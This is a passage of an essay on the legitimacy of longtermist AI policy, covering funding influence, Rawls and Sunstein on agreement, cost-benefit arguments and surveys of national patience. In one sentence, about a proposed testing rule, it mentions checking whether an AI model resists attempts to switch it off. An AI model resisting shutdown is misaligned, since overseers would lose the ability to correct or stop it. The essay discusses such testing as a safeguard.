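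In the first version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) reported that Open Philanthropy had so far granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Spent on bednets at $4,000 per life saved, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, that money could have saved about 49,000 people. But Open Philanthropy was giving away private donors' money, and its choice of cause forced nobody to do anything. Such a burden bears more directly on legitimacy when governments impose it through binding rules.

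*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, warns that stopping AI development could deprive people of its benefits now. Jecker and her co-authors give examples of such benefits, including two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI and image scanning that detects cases radiologists might miss. They grant that longtermists could allow narrow medical systems while halting more general ones, but doubt anyone could reliably tell in advance which research was dangerous. If a halt did stop medical AI, a country with ten radiologists would find it much harder to manage without it than a country with thousands.

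CEPS also says that longtermists want a discount rate of zero, whereas ordinary policy analysis allows for the risk that a benefit never arrives. This is partly a misreading, because a zero rate of pure time preference still lets longtermists discount a benefit for that risk.

CEPS fears that longtermists would restrict AI too much, whereas Crary argued in 2026 that they give AI companies an excuse to carry on. If building safe superhuman AI is humanity's most important philanthropic project, then biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use can seem justified. Both could be right, since some longtermists want to stop the most advanced AI and others want to build it carefully. Researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

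Longtermists can reply that extinction would kill poor people too. A farmer in Bangladesh who bears part of the burden of AI safety gets some protection for herself and her children, as well as for people in the far future. This is a good reply if the danger may arrive within their lifetimes, but the argument then no longer depends on concern for the far future. It also leaves open how to divide the burden. Everyone gains from preventing extinction, but poorer people can still object to bearing as much of the burden as richer people.

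A policy can lack both kinds of legitimacy if it divides losses unfairly. If rich states imposed a halt and left poor ones to bear the losses, the poor states would have no duty to accept it, and their citizens probably wouldn't think they had one. But this objection would be much weaker if the rich states shared the medical benefits of existing AI and paid compensation.

### Who sets the agenda

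Donors can turn a private concern into a public priority by paying people who advise governments. In 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich. According to Loi and colleagues, Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Few organisations in poor countries could buy this kind of access, though the placement doesn't prove that the fellow changed any policy. Crary adds that the public helps pay for such influence, because tax exemptions for charities cost the state money that voters could otherwise have directed.

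Jecker and her co-authors see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. Loi and colleagues explain why warnings of extinction might suit an AI company. If its AI stays under control, its profits are safe, and if not, profits will no longer matter. The warnings cost the company nothing in the near term, whereas having to answer for present harms could be expensive.

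This explanation fits some warnings better than others. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from rival camps in the AI debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and no AI company would profit from a halt. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, dismisses such fears and treats regulation as an obstacle. Crary herself says that there has been a shift from warnings of doom towards acceleration during Donald Trump's second term. Industry leaders would have had less reason to move away from fear of extinction if it served the industry so well.

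Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that prominent writers on extinction risk, such as Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, favour government by experts over wider democratic debate. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. They point out that during the Cold War, the danger of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The study concerned floods and earthquakes, not AI, but it is a reason to doubt that emergency powers make people safer.

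Funders may also affect which criticisms people dare to publish. In a post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish the paper, and over whether effective altruist donors would then refuse to fund them and their institutions. This is her account, and it doesn't show that any donor withdrew funding, but researchers who fear losing money can censor themselves without being asked to.

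Longtermists can accept much of this. Their fear of lock-in gives them a reason to worry about unaccountable power. They could support disclosure of who pays for policy advice, or more public money for research, without changing their minds about the future. They might add that every field attracts people who care about its subject, and that nobody objects when malaria researchers care unusually strongly about malaria. Cremer and Kemp would answer that existential-risk researchers are seeking influence over policies that affect everyone. The UN secretary-general has already taken up their ideas in a report, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was Britain's prime minister.

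This is the most serious of the four objections for normative legitimacy, because it concerns who has the right to decide, which even a sound argument can't settle. If a government adopts a rule because a foundation paid for the advice, citizens have a complaint even when the rule is wise. They would have the same complaint if an oil company had paid for it. The remedy in both cases is to change how governments take advice and, for global rules, which countries help write them.

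Sociological legitimacy depends partly on what people find out. If the public learned that AI companies had funded the experts behind an AI treaty, many people might stop seeing the treaty as legitimate, even if the experts were right. Its supporters would then need to defend it with reasons that people could accept without trusting those experts or sharing their philosophy.

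## The case for defending the same AI policies on other grounds

People who reject longtermism may still want some of the rules that longtermists propose, and the two groups don't have to agree on the reasons. Suppose a government bars companies from releasing a very capable AI model until an independent body has tested whether it helps people make a pathogen, resists attempts to switch it off or gives dangerous medical advice. A longtermist might support this rule because extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. A nurse in Manila might support it because her hospital is about to buy the model, and a Catholic bishop because he believes people must answer for the tools they make.

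### Agreement for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls thought a whole political system could rest on this sort of agreement. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) starts from the fact that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life. Only an oppressive state could make them all accept one doctrine. But they might reach what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus on a limited set of principles for their main institutions, which each of them could affirm from within their own doctrine. For example, a devout Muslim might support freedom of worship because he thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because she wants to be left alone.

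He contrasts it with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while it suits everyone's interests. For example, two AI companies might accept outside testing because each fears the other will release something dangerous first. Once one is far ahead, it may lobby to abolish the tests. The bishop has no such reason to withdraw his support, which is moral and doesn't depend on who is ahead.

Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a constitutional democracy, so an AI testing law is narrower than what he had in mind. He also considered utilitarianism one of the doctrines too broad to be a society's shared basis. On his account, a government should not base its institutions on the sum of all future welfare or on scripture.

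An idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein fits a single rule better. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without discussing their deepest principles. When an abstract question divides them, they turn to a more specific one. The nurse, the bishop and the longtermist could all accept that a company shouldn't grade its own tests. Because they share this modest reason, the testing rule could meet even the consensus version of public justification.

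*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy researchers, some of whom worry mainly about present harms and others about the long term. It proposes that the two camps work together on policies they both want, without first settling which concern matters more.

People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree about all the specifics. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. "Safe AI" is another, and two governments can sign a declaration supporting it while meaning quite different things. To write a testing rule, they have to choose which tests to run and what happens to a model that fails. Our longtermist might want to block any model with a one in 100,000 chance of ending humanity. The nurse may care more about wrong drug doses, and may not want to lose a useful model over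 such a remote danger. They can easily agree to run both tests, but they will disagree about a model that passes the medical test and fails the extinction test.

### Counting only people alive now

The best-developed alternative to the longtermist argument rests on benefits to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution.

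That method puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, though it isn't meant to measure what a particular person's life is worth.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates of the danger over the next century, they derive a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such an event. They then consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation goes as follows:

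1. In a global catastrophe, at least five in nine people would die, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
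5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefits to living Americans alone therefore justify the package's cost. Several of these assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the package. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

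The 0.1-point figure is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If it prevented a catastrophe in only one of two thousand worlds, the benefit to living Americans would fall to about $260 billion and the package would fail on their cautious assumptions. They also take their estimates of the underlying risks largely from Ord, who is a longtermist. Someone who distrusts longtermists' estimates of the danger has the same reason to distrust them here, even though the argument no longer mentions the far future.

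This weakness affects AI more than pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures, which make up most of the package, from experience, because a pandemic about as bad as COVID-19 happens roughly once a century. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes. But they allot only about $10 billion to AI safety and governance, and by their own cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 50,000. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is much smaller than Ord does could still accept this argument.

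### What rich and poor countries would pay

A simpler version of the calculation shows how much the answer depends on income. Assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone, ignore discounting, and suppose a policy cuts each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. These are the results for a rich country and a poor one:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 330 million | 200 million |
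| Expected lives saved | 330,000 | 200,000 |
| Value per statistical life | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Most the policy is worth | $3.3 trillion | $100 billion |
| Most it is worth per person | $10,000 | $500 |

People in the poor country may fear death just as much, but they have less money to spend on avoiding it. In this example, they account for 38% of the lives saved but 3% of the benefit measured in dollars.

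Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure too expensive for one country may be worth funding for a coalition that splits the cost. Whether every member gains depends on how they split it. If a $1 trillion programme protected these two countries and they paid the same amount per head, the poor country would owe about $377 billion, nearly four times what the programme is worth to it. If they paid in proportion to their dollar benefits, the poor country would owe about $29 billion and the rich one $971 billion, and both would gain.

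Even $29 billion might be too much to ask, because it would save an expected 200,000 lives at about $147,000 each, whereas bednets save a life for around $4,000. A health minister in the poor country should buy nets first, as long as they save lives at that price. She could consistently believe that AI is dangerous, support the programme and refuse to pay for it.

The same reasoning applies to restrictions. Suppose a halt to AI development cost the poor country $150 billion in lost income and medicines. The halt would still look excellent for the world as a whole, because the rich country would gain $3.3 trillion, but the poor country would lose $50 billion overall. The rich country could make up that loss with less than 2% of its gain. If it refused, the interests of people alive today would give the poor country no reason to accept the halt.

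These dollar values are a fair guide to what each country can be asked to pay, but using them to decide whose lives to protect would be a mistake. A worldwide sum would count one life in the rich country as much as twenty in the poor one, so a policy that moved danger from rich people to poor people could pass the test. Few people in the poor country would regard such a policy as legitimate, and they would be right.

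### Where the two justifications part

Whether a government counts future people makes little difference to the case for outside testing and a moderate research budget. It matters more when a policy would reduce the risk only very slightly. Suppose a $100 million programme would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If the government counts only the eight billion people alive today, the programme would save eight lives in expectation, while bednets would save 25,000 for the same money. If it also counts 100 trillion possible future people, the programme would save about 100,000 lives in expectation, four times as many as the bednets.

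Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because a government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad could justify almost any sacrifice to make extinction slightly less likely. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

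They also think the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because precautions overlap, so each further one does less once a government has bought the best. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation, the combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut this to 0.5%. An early-warning system that halved the second would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points, although it would have removed 0.5 on its own.

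This defense works well for spending. A long halt to AI development is harder to defend this way, because it might greatly reduce the risk but leave living people much worse off. Bostrom has written about both sides of this choice, and his answers differ greatly depending on whose interests he counts.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still argues that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. On this view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

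Nobody alive today would benefit from a world made safe 10 million years from now. Bostrom already saw this in 2003, and noted that someone who cared about existing people would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that trade-off for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligent medicine could extend this to 1,400, then launching it at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as

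(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people would live for 60 more years instead, the highest risk that leaves them no worse off is 33%, and if they would gain only two years, it is about 5%.

Most of Bostrom's paper asks how long to wait when safety research is making AI less dangerous. In his basic model, a year's delay costs each person a 2.5% chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by about two percentage points, which roughly matches what people lose by waiting, since those who die in that year would have had an 80% chance of a much longer life. The best delay is therefore short. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by about five points, and a longer wait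 makes sense. These are some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that maximise the life expectancy of people alive now:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

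Impatience can lengthen these delays. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who value all their future years equally do best to launch at once, while people who discount the future at 3% a year do best to wait 29 years. Centuries of extra life are worth less to impatient people, so they have less reason to risk the next few decades for them. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good, they should launch at once too. So a survey that found one nation more patient than another wouldn't show which should want AI sooner.

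Bostrom also finds that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. This complicates the complaint that longtermists make the poor sacrifice for the future. A long halt could do the most harm to the people who are worst off now, even if a rich country compensated their governments.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole direction of Bostrom's argument, which he reads as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence. He calls such a rush abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations. He also recognises that a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. But his comparison with surgery is flawed in a way that matters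 for legitimacy, because a heart patient can refuse the operation, while most of the eight billion people affected by a company's launch of superintelligence would never have been asked.

Other writers think longtermists have distorted the debate. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing, medicine or even war comes from *Astronomical Waste*. Anyone who drops that belief has to consider the cures that a halt to AI development would delay.

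A case for a long halt based on the interests of people alive now could also be fragile. People who supported the halt because they feared death might turn against it once AI seemed likely to cure ageing. Rawls saw this instability in agreements based on interests. Support for outside testing is less exposed to it. In Bostrom's model, adding safety tests makes people alive now better off, because a decision-maker can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. The tests help only if those in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

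Policies that would benefit only people centuries from now can't be justified by benefits to people alive today. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a few survivors could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild, since hardly anyone alive now would get a place in one. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, annual funding would come to $1.65 billion.

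This lets a society's intergenerational concern count without forcing anyone to share it, but it measures wealth as well as concern. If people in the poor country cared just as much about distant descendants but had a twentieth of the income, they might offer 25 cents each, or $50 million in total, and a coalition that judged concern by the money offered would conclude that they hardly cared.

### Sincere reasons and hidden motives

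Critics may suspect that longtermists use present-generation arguments to hide their real motives. A longtermist who talks to voters about their own safety may be thinking about trillions of future people in other galaxies. Voters who found out could feel tricked, especially if a longtermist foundation had paid for the policy advice.

Rawls offers the beginnings of a reply. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he says that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. They don't have to offer every reason they have, or the one that motivates them most. A Christian politician may want a new hospital because of the parable of the Good Samaritan and defend it by citing the death rate. She is honest as long as she thinks the death rate is a sufficient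 reason.

To check whether the benefits to people alive now are sufficient to justify a policy, one can ask a longtermist official whether she would still want it if she cared only about those people. She can probably answer yes for outside testing. But suppose she wants a thirty-year ban on superintelligence, accepts Bostrom's model and thinks the risk is 5%. Her own views then imply that people alive now would be better off with almost no delay. If she tells them that the ban is for their benefit, she is giving a reason she doesn't believe. An adviser does the same if he privately thinks a programme would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points but writes 0.1 because the programme would otherwise fail the test. He would be hard to catch because nobody can measure the true figure.

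Shulman and Thornley consider and reject the strategy of arguing for cost-benefit analysis in public while pressing officials in private to go further. They argue that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people have reason to fear a group that might use power to burden the present for the sake of the future. They want longtermists to commit to the limits set by cost-benefit analysis and citizens' moral concern, and to help write those limits into law. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to care more about the future, but they would have to do it openly.

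Longtermists don't need to hide their motives. Rawls's requirement applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, not to universities, churches or charities. Even in official debate, people may appeal to their own religion or philosophy if they also give public reasons in due course. A senator could say that she supports outside testing for the sake of people a thousand years from now, and then explain why someone who doesn't care about those people should support it too. This would satisfy Rawls's requirement and leave voters less to discover later about her motives.

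Openness doesn't make the public reason neutral between cultures. A farmer who believes he holds his land in trust for his descendants may find it offensive to put a dollar value on survival. He can still support the testing rule for his own reasons, which is the advantage of asking only for convergence. Rawls's account is less helpful across borders because it describes what citizens of a democracy owe one another, and a treaty on AI would also bind people who have no vote in the countries that wrote it.

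### The questions in dispute

Each of the three views on longtermist AI priorities depends on factual claims, and evidence can settle some of these at least in part:

- How much do societies differ in future orientation, and on which measure? Large differences in patience would do little damage to the claim that concern for the future is already shared. Large differences in intergenerational concern would do a lot.
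- What do people think they owe to future generations, and how much would they give up for them? Researchers have asked people in seven countries which reasons for protecting those generations they find persuasive. If people in different countries choose different reasons, governments will have to rely on convergence.
- What do ethical and religious traditions support? Critics who call longtermism narrow would have a weaker case if many traditions had moral horizons of thousands of years. If the horizons are shorter, the traditions might still support outside testing, and more durably than self-interest would.
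- Which appeals persuade people? Researchers have tested different messages about AI. If a future-generations message works as well as an appeal to people's own safety, longtermists have less to gain from changing the subject.
- Who decides? People can agree on a rule and on the reasons for it while disagreeing about who should write the tests. A country that pays 97% of the cost may expect to write them itself, and people in the poorer country would still have to live with the results.

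## How far societies differ in future orientation

Researchers have ranked countries by future orientation in several ways, and the rankings disagree. Eastern Europe, for example, looks much more far-sighted on the best-known cultural scale than in the largest survey of patience. The rankings differ partly because researchers asked different questions and partly because they surveyed different groups of people.

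### Thrift, perseverance and planning

Hofstede's scale of long-term orientation runs from 0 to 100. Germany and China score near the top, Egypt and Iran near the bottom, and the United States in between. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) lists the four questions behind the scale. They cover how much a person values thrift and whether they agree that persistent effort is the surest way to results, as one would expect, but also how much they value doing a service to a friend and how proud they are of their citizenship.

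The last two seem to have little to do with the future. In Hofstede's scheme, national pride and respect for tradition belong to the short-term end of the scale. A farmer who reveres his ancestors and means to pass on their land and customs intact could get a low score even if he cares a great deal about his descendants.

Falk and colleagues also point out that Hofstede's data came mainly from IBM employees, who were not typical of their countries. Hofstede and Michael Minkov later recalculated the scale from the World Values Survey, which uses representative samples, and extended it to more than 90 countries. This fixed much of the sampling problem, but the scale still measures a cluster of values that prominently includes thrift but nothing about future people.

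The GLOBE project, an international study of leadership and culture, asked managers how much people in their society plan for the future and how much they should. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) reports a weak negative correlation (−0.27) between the two answers across 58 societies. Managers tended to want more planning where they saw less of it.

The tendency is weak, and the explanation is that a GLOBE score for values partly reflects dissatisfaction with how things are. People whose neighbours all have pensions may think there is enough planning already, while people who have watched a government abandon half-built power stations may want more. Mubarak's account of Nigeria fits the second case.

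### Patience with one's own money

The Global Preference Survey measures patience more directly. In 2012, Gallup interviewed representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries for Falk and colleagues. Each person made five choices between a hypothetical payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The later payment rose or fell depending on the previous answer, to narrow down the amount that would make the two options equally attractive. The researchers set the payments in proportion to household income in each country and told people to assume there was no inflation. Respondents also rated their general willingness to give something up today for a greater benefit later.

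The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. The United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.73 standard deviations of individual scores above the world average, and Western Europe averaged 0.49 above it. The other regional averages ranged from almost exactly the world average in South and East Asia to 0.21 below it in South America.

These differences in patience don't clearly support the critics who call longtermism a Western outlook, because they concern people's willingness to wait for their own money. Falk and colleagues also measured altruism, by asking how much of an unexpected €1,000 people would donate and how willing they were to give to good causes. Across countries, patience and altruism were unrelated (correlation −0.01). Patience also tended to be lower where family ties were stronger. These results give no reason to think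 that people in the most patient countries care more about anyone else's future.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, put similar choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later offer rose to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Elsewhere, the sums were the same share of a typical local income. The researchers also asked about debts, larger sums and longer delays, then scored each person from 0 (always chose the patient option) to 19 (never chose it). National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. The samples were small, typically about 200 people per country, and some were not representative.

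Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula for hyperbolic discounting:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *V* is what a reward is worth to someone now, *A* is its amount, *D* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose a woman values $500 now and $550 in a year equally. Then 500 = 550 / (1 + *k*), so her *k* is 0.1 a year. If it took $750 to make her wait, her *k* would be 0.5.

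Her *k* measures how she discounts money, not other people's lives. If she discounted lives at the same rate, she would have to consider one death today as bad as 11 deaths a century from now, and her answer about the $550 doesn't commit her to that. She may want the money now because her rent is due, because she doubts that anyone will pay her in a year, or because she expects prices to rise. If prices rose by 50%, the $550 would buy only what $367 buys today. None of these reasons implies that a stranger's life matters less because it comes later.

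She is also choosing between two times in her own life, and she has every right to make herself poorer next year, whereas a decision about future generations puts the loss on other people. She could discount her own money steeply and still believe that people count equally whenever they live.

Even for money, *k* isn't a fixed trait. In the survey by Ruggeri and colleagues, about 14% of people became more patient when the sums were ten times larger, although the percentage they would gain by waiting was the same. If a person's *k* can change with the size of the sum, it is weak evidence of what she would give up to prevent human extinction.

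### What countries do for later generations

Jamie McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index gives about 120 countries a score out of 100. The score is based on nine environmental, economic and social indicators rather than on what people say about themselves, and countries lose points for producing fossil fuels. Of the national measures, this index comes closest to describing what people do for future generations.

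It is still a poor measure of intergenerational concern, because good results also depend on money and competent government. A poor country could score badly even if everyone in it worried about their great-grandchildren. An oil state might score badly too, even if it saved the proceeds for later generations. McQuilkin makes the deduction partly because such savings would otherwise make the country look better than it should.

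Older nations tend to score higher on this index. In *National Differences in Age and Future-Oriented Indicators Relate to Environmental Performance*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) tested Gott's principle, the idea that people who don't know how long something will last tend to guess that it is about halfway through its life. A citizen of an 800-year-old country might therefore expect it to last another 800 years, and so have more reason to look after its future.

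The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between a nation's age and its solidarity score was 0.26, so age accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Age was not significantly related to long-term orientation or patience. Older nations also tend to be better governed, and good government alone, rather than Gott's principle, may explain their higher scores.

Measuring a nation's age is also a problem. Syropoulos and colleagues counted from the year a state was established, which dates Nigeria to 1960. But some Yoruba and Hausa cities are many centuries old, and their residents may feel they belong to something much older than the Nigerian state. Ranking countries by this measure partly separates former colonies from the countries that ruled them.

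### How far the measures agree

These are some of the correlations between national averages that Falk, Rieger, Syropoulos and their colleagues report:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Patience (76-country survey) and GLOBE planning practices | 0.68 |
| Patience (61-country survey) and intergenerational solidarity | 0.58 |
| Patience (76-country survey) and long-term orientation | 0.44 |
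| Long-term orientation and intergenerational solidarity | 0.39 |
| Patience (76-country survey) and wanting children to learn thrift | 0.09 |
| Patience (76-country survey) and GLOBE planning values | −0.54 |

Most of the measures are related. Rieger and colleagues combined ten of them, from six studies, and found a single factor that explained 31% of the variation between countries. That is enough to show that the survey results don't just reflect accidents of wording, but more than two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained. To build their index, they had to count a desire for more planning as a sign of impatience, because it was most common in countries that were impatient on other measures.

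Surveys of patience agree better with one another. Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compared the main international data sets in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* and found broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between methods. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of their work, country rankings were remarkably stable when the samples were representative. So national differences in patience are probably real. But they are differences only in patience, and a critic who cited them to show that Western countries care more about the future would have to ignore GLOBE's planning values, which point the other way.

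### Differences within countries

National rankings also don't show how much people in the same country differ. Differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation in patience among the 80,000 people in the Global Preference Survey; the rest is within countries. Ruggeri and colleagues found that differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in their scores.

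Some of the variation within countries is noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Falk and colleagues calculate that, on a very cautious assumption about noise, the true share of variation that lies between countries would be about three times the measured share. They are confident that the true share is below half.

To see what 13.5% means, suppose one country is more patient than average and another is less patient, each by one standard deviation of the national averages, and we pick one person at random from each. If patience follows a bell curve in both countries, the person from the more patient country will be more patient about 71% of the time. If the share of variation between countries is really three times as large, the figure is about 88%. Knowing where people live would help you guess how patient they are, but you would often be wrong.

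Every country in these surveys has many patient people and many impatient ones, so it is misleading to talk as if each culture had its own attitude to the future. But the figures don't show that culture is unimportant. Nigeria contains several large cultures, so some of the variation within the country could be cultural. A modest difference between averages can also affect which laws a parliament passes, even if it does little to predict how patient any one voter is.

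Drawing conclusions about individuals from national averages is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. For example, according to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, yet richer countries frequently have a lower average willingness to take them. The averages alone would suggest that wealth makes people cautious, the reverse of what the individual data suggest.

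Ruggeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch for patience. People in more unequal countries discounted the future more steeply, but a person's income relative to the local median made no significant difference to their overall score, which national averages alone could not have shown. Inequality may make rich and poor alike less patient, perhaps because everyone has less reason to trust the future.

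### Poverty or culture

In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues studied countries and individuals separately to try to avoid the ecological fallacy. They first compared 144 countries. Poorer countries and more unequal countries scored lower on both long-term orientation and intergenerational solidarity. Inequality was measured with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, if everyone has the same income, to 100, if one person has all of it. A country with a Gini coefficient ten points higher scored about 11 points lower on long-term orientation and 8 points lower on solidarity. Adjusting for democracy, GDP and population reduced these gaps to 9 and 6 points.

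The second gap arises partly because the Gini coefficient is one of the nine indicators in McQuilkin's index. Law and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the result.

They then analysed Eurobarometer survey answers from 123,502 people in 34 European countries, collected between 2009 and 2011. Respondents said how far they agreed on the need to "reform to benefit future generations", even if this required "some sacrifices" in the present. They also placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from the lowest level in society to the highest. People who placed themselves higher agreed more strongly, with a difference of about 0.4 points between the top and bottom steps on a scale from 1 to 4.

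That is a small difference, and the question's wording may have inflated it. Europe was in a financial crisis, so respondents could easily have taken "reform" and "sacrifices" to mean cuts to wages and pensions. A cleaner in Athens might have cared very much about her grandchildren but disagreed with the statement because she expected people like her to make all the sacrifices.

Only 7% of the variation in these answers lay between countries, even less than for patience. The gap in felt obligation between high-status and low-status people was wider in more equal countries, but people in unequal countries did not, on average, feel significantly less obligation. This weakens the case that inequality itself reduces concern for future generations. Inequality may instead affect what governments manage to do, which is closer to what McQuilkin's index measures.

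The last study was an experiment with 1,264 Americans. Law and colleagues gave them $5, $10 or $20 in points, which they could keep or donate to charities that protect future generations, and carried out the choices of ten people picked at random. People who received more gave more, but they gave the same share. Knowing that others had received different amounts made no significant difference. But the share they gave rose by about two percentage points for each step higher that they placed themselves on the social ladder in real life.

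Law and colleagues suggest that years of hardship may affect generosity towards the future in a way that a small windfall cannot. That is plausible, but the study randomized only the windfall, so people of higher social status may differ in other ways, such as education, that also make them more generous. Agreement with longtermist ethics predicted the share people gave about twice as strongly as social status did.

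Poverty may affect how much people think about the future. Basilici, Gorla and colleagues (2025), in *Future Orientation in Adolescents*, describe a theory that people with few resources focus on getting through the present. A rival theory is that scarcity makes people plan more carefully, because mistakes would hurt them more. Basilici and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that favours the first theory, though the link it found between social status and future orientation was small.

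Research on patience puts more emphasis on people's circumstances. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people with more savings and other assets were generally more willing to wait for money, and that people discounted future money much more steeply where inflation was very high. They consider it rational to take money now rather than wait in such conditions. But it is hard to tell which causes which. Rieger and colleagues point out that countries with patient people may grow rich by saving, while people in rich countries can be patient because their future is more predictable.

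Some evidence favours a cultural explanation. Becker and colleagues found that populations differ more in patience the longer ago they last shared an ancestor, which suggests that parents pass attitudes down to their children. Falk and colleagues also found relatively low patience in East and South Asia, except in China, Japan and South Korea. Neither finding rules out an effect of wealth, since closely related populations often live near each other and have similar climates and economies. Poverty can also shape a culture if it lasts long enough. A family that has lost its savings to inflation three times may teach its children not to save, and the children may keep spending quickly after prices settle.

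Circumstances probably explain much of the difference in patience between countries, and culture explains some of the rest. Much less is known about intergenerational concern. Law and colleagues studied individuals only in Europe and the United States, so they could not test whether poverty has the same effect on this concern in Kenya or Bolivia. They think the link between the two might be weaker in cultures that emphasise stewardship for later generations.

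The reason a society gives the future little weight matters for the legitimacy of a longtermist AI treaty. If the reason is its values, the treaty would ask its people to act against them. If the reason is poverty, they may accept the treaty's aims but be unable to afford its costs. In either case, a rich country could not dismiss a poor country's objections by calling its people impatient. Researchers have to ask those people directly to find out what they think they owe to later generations, and some have begun to do so.

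## What people in different countries think is owed to future generations

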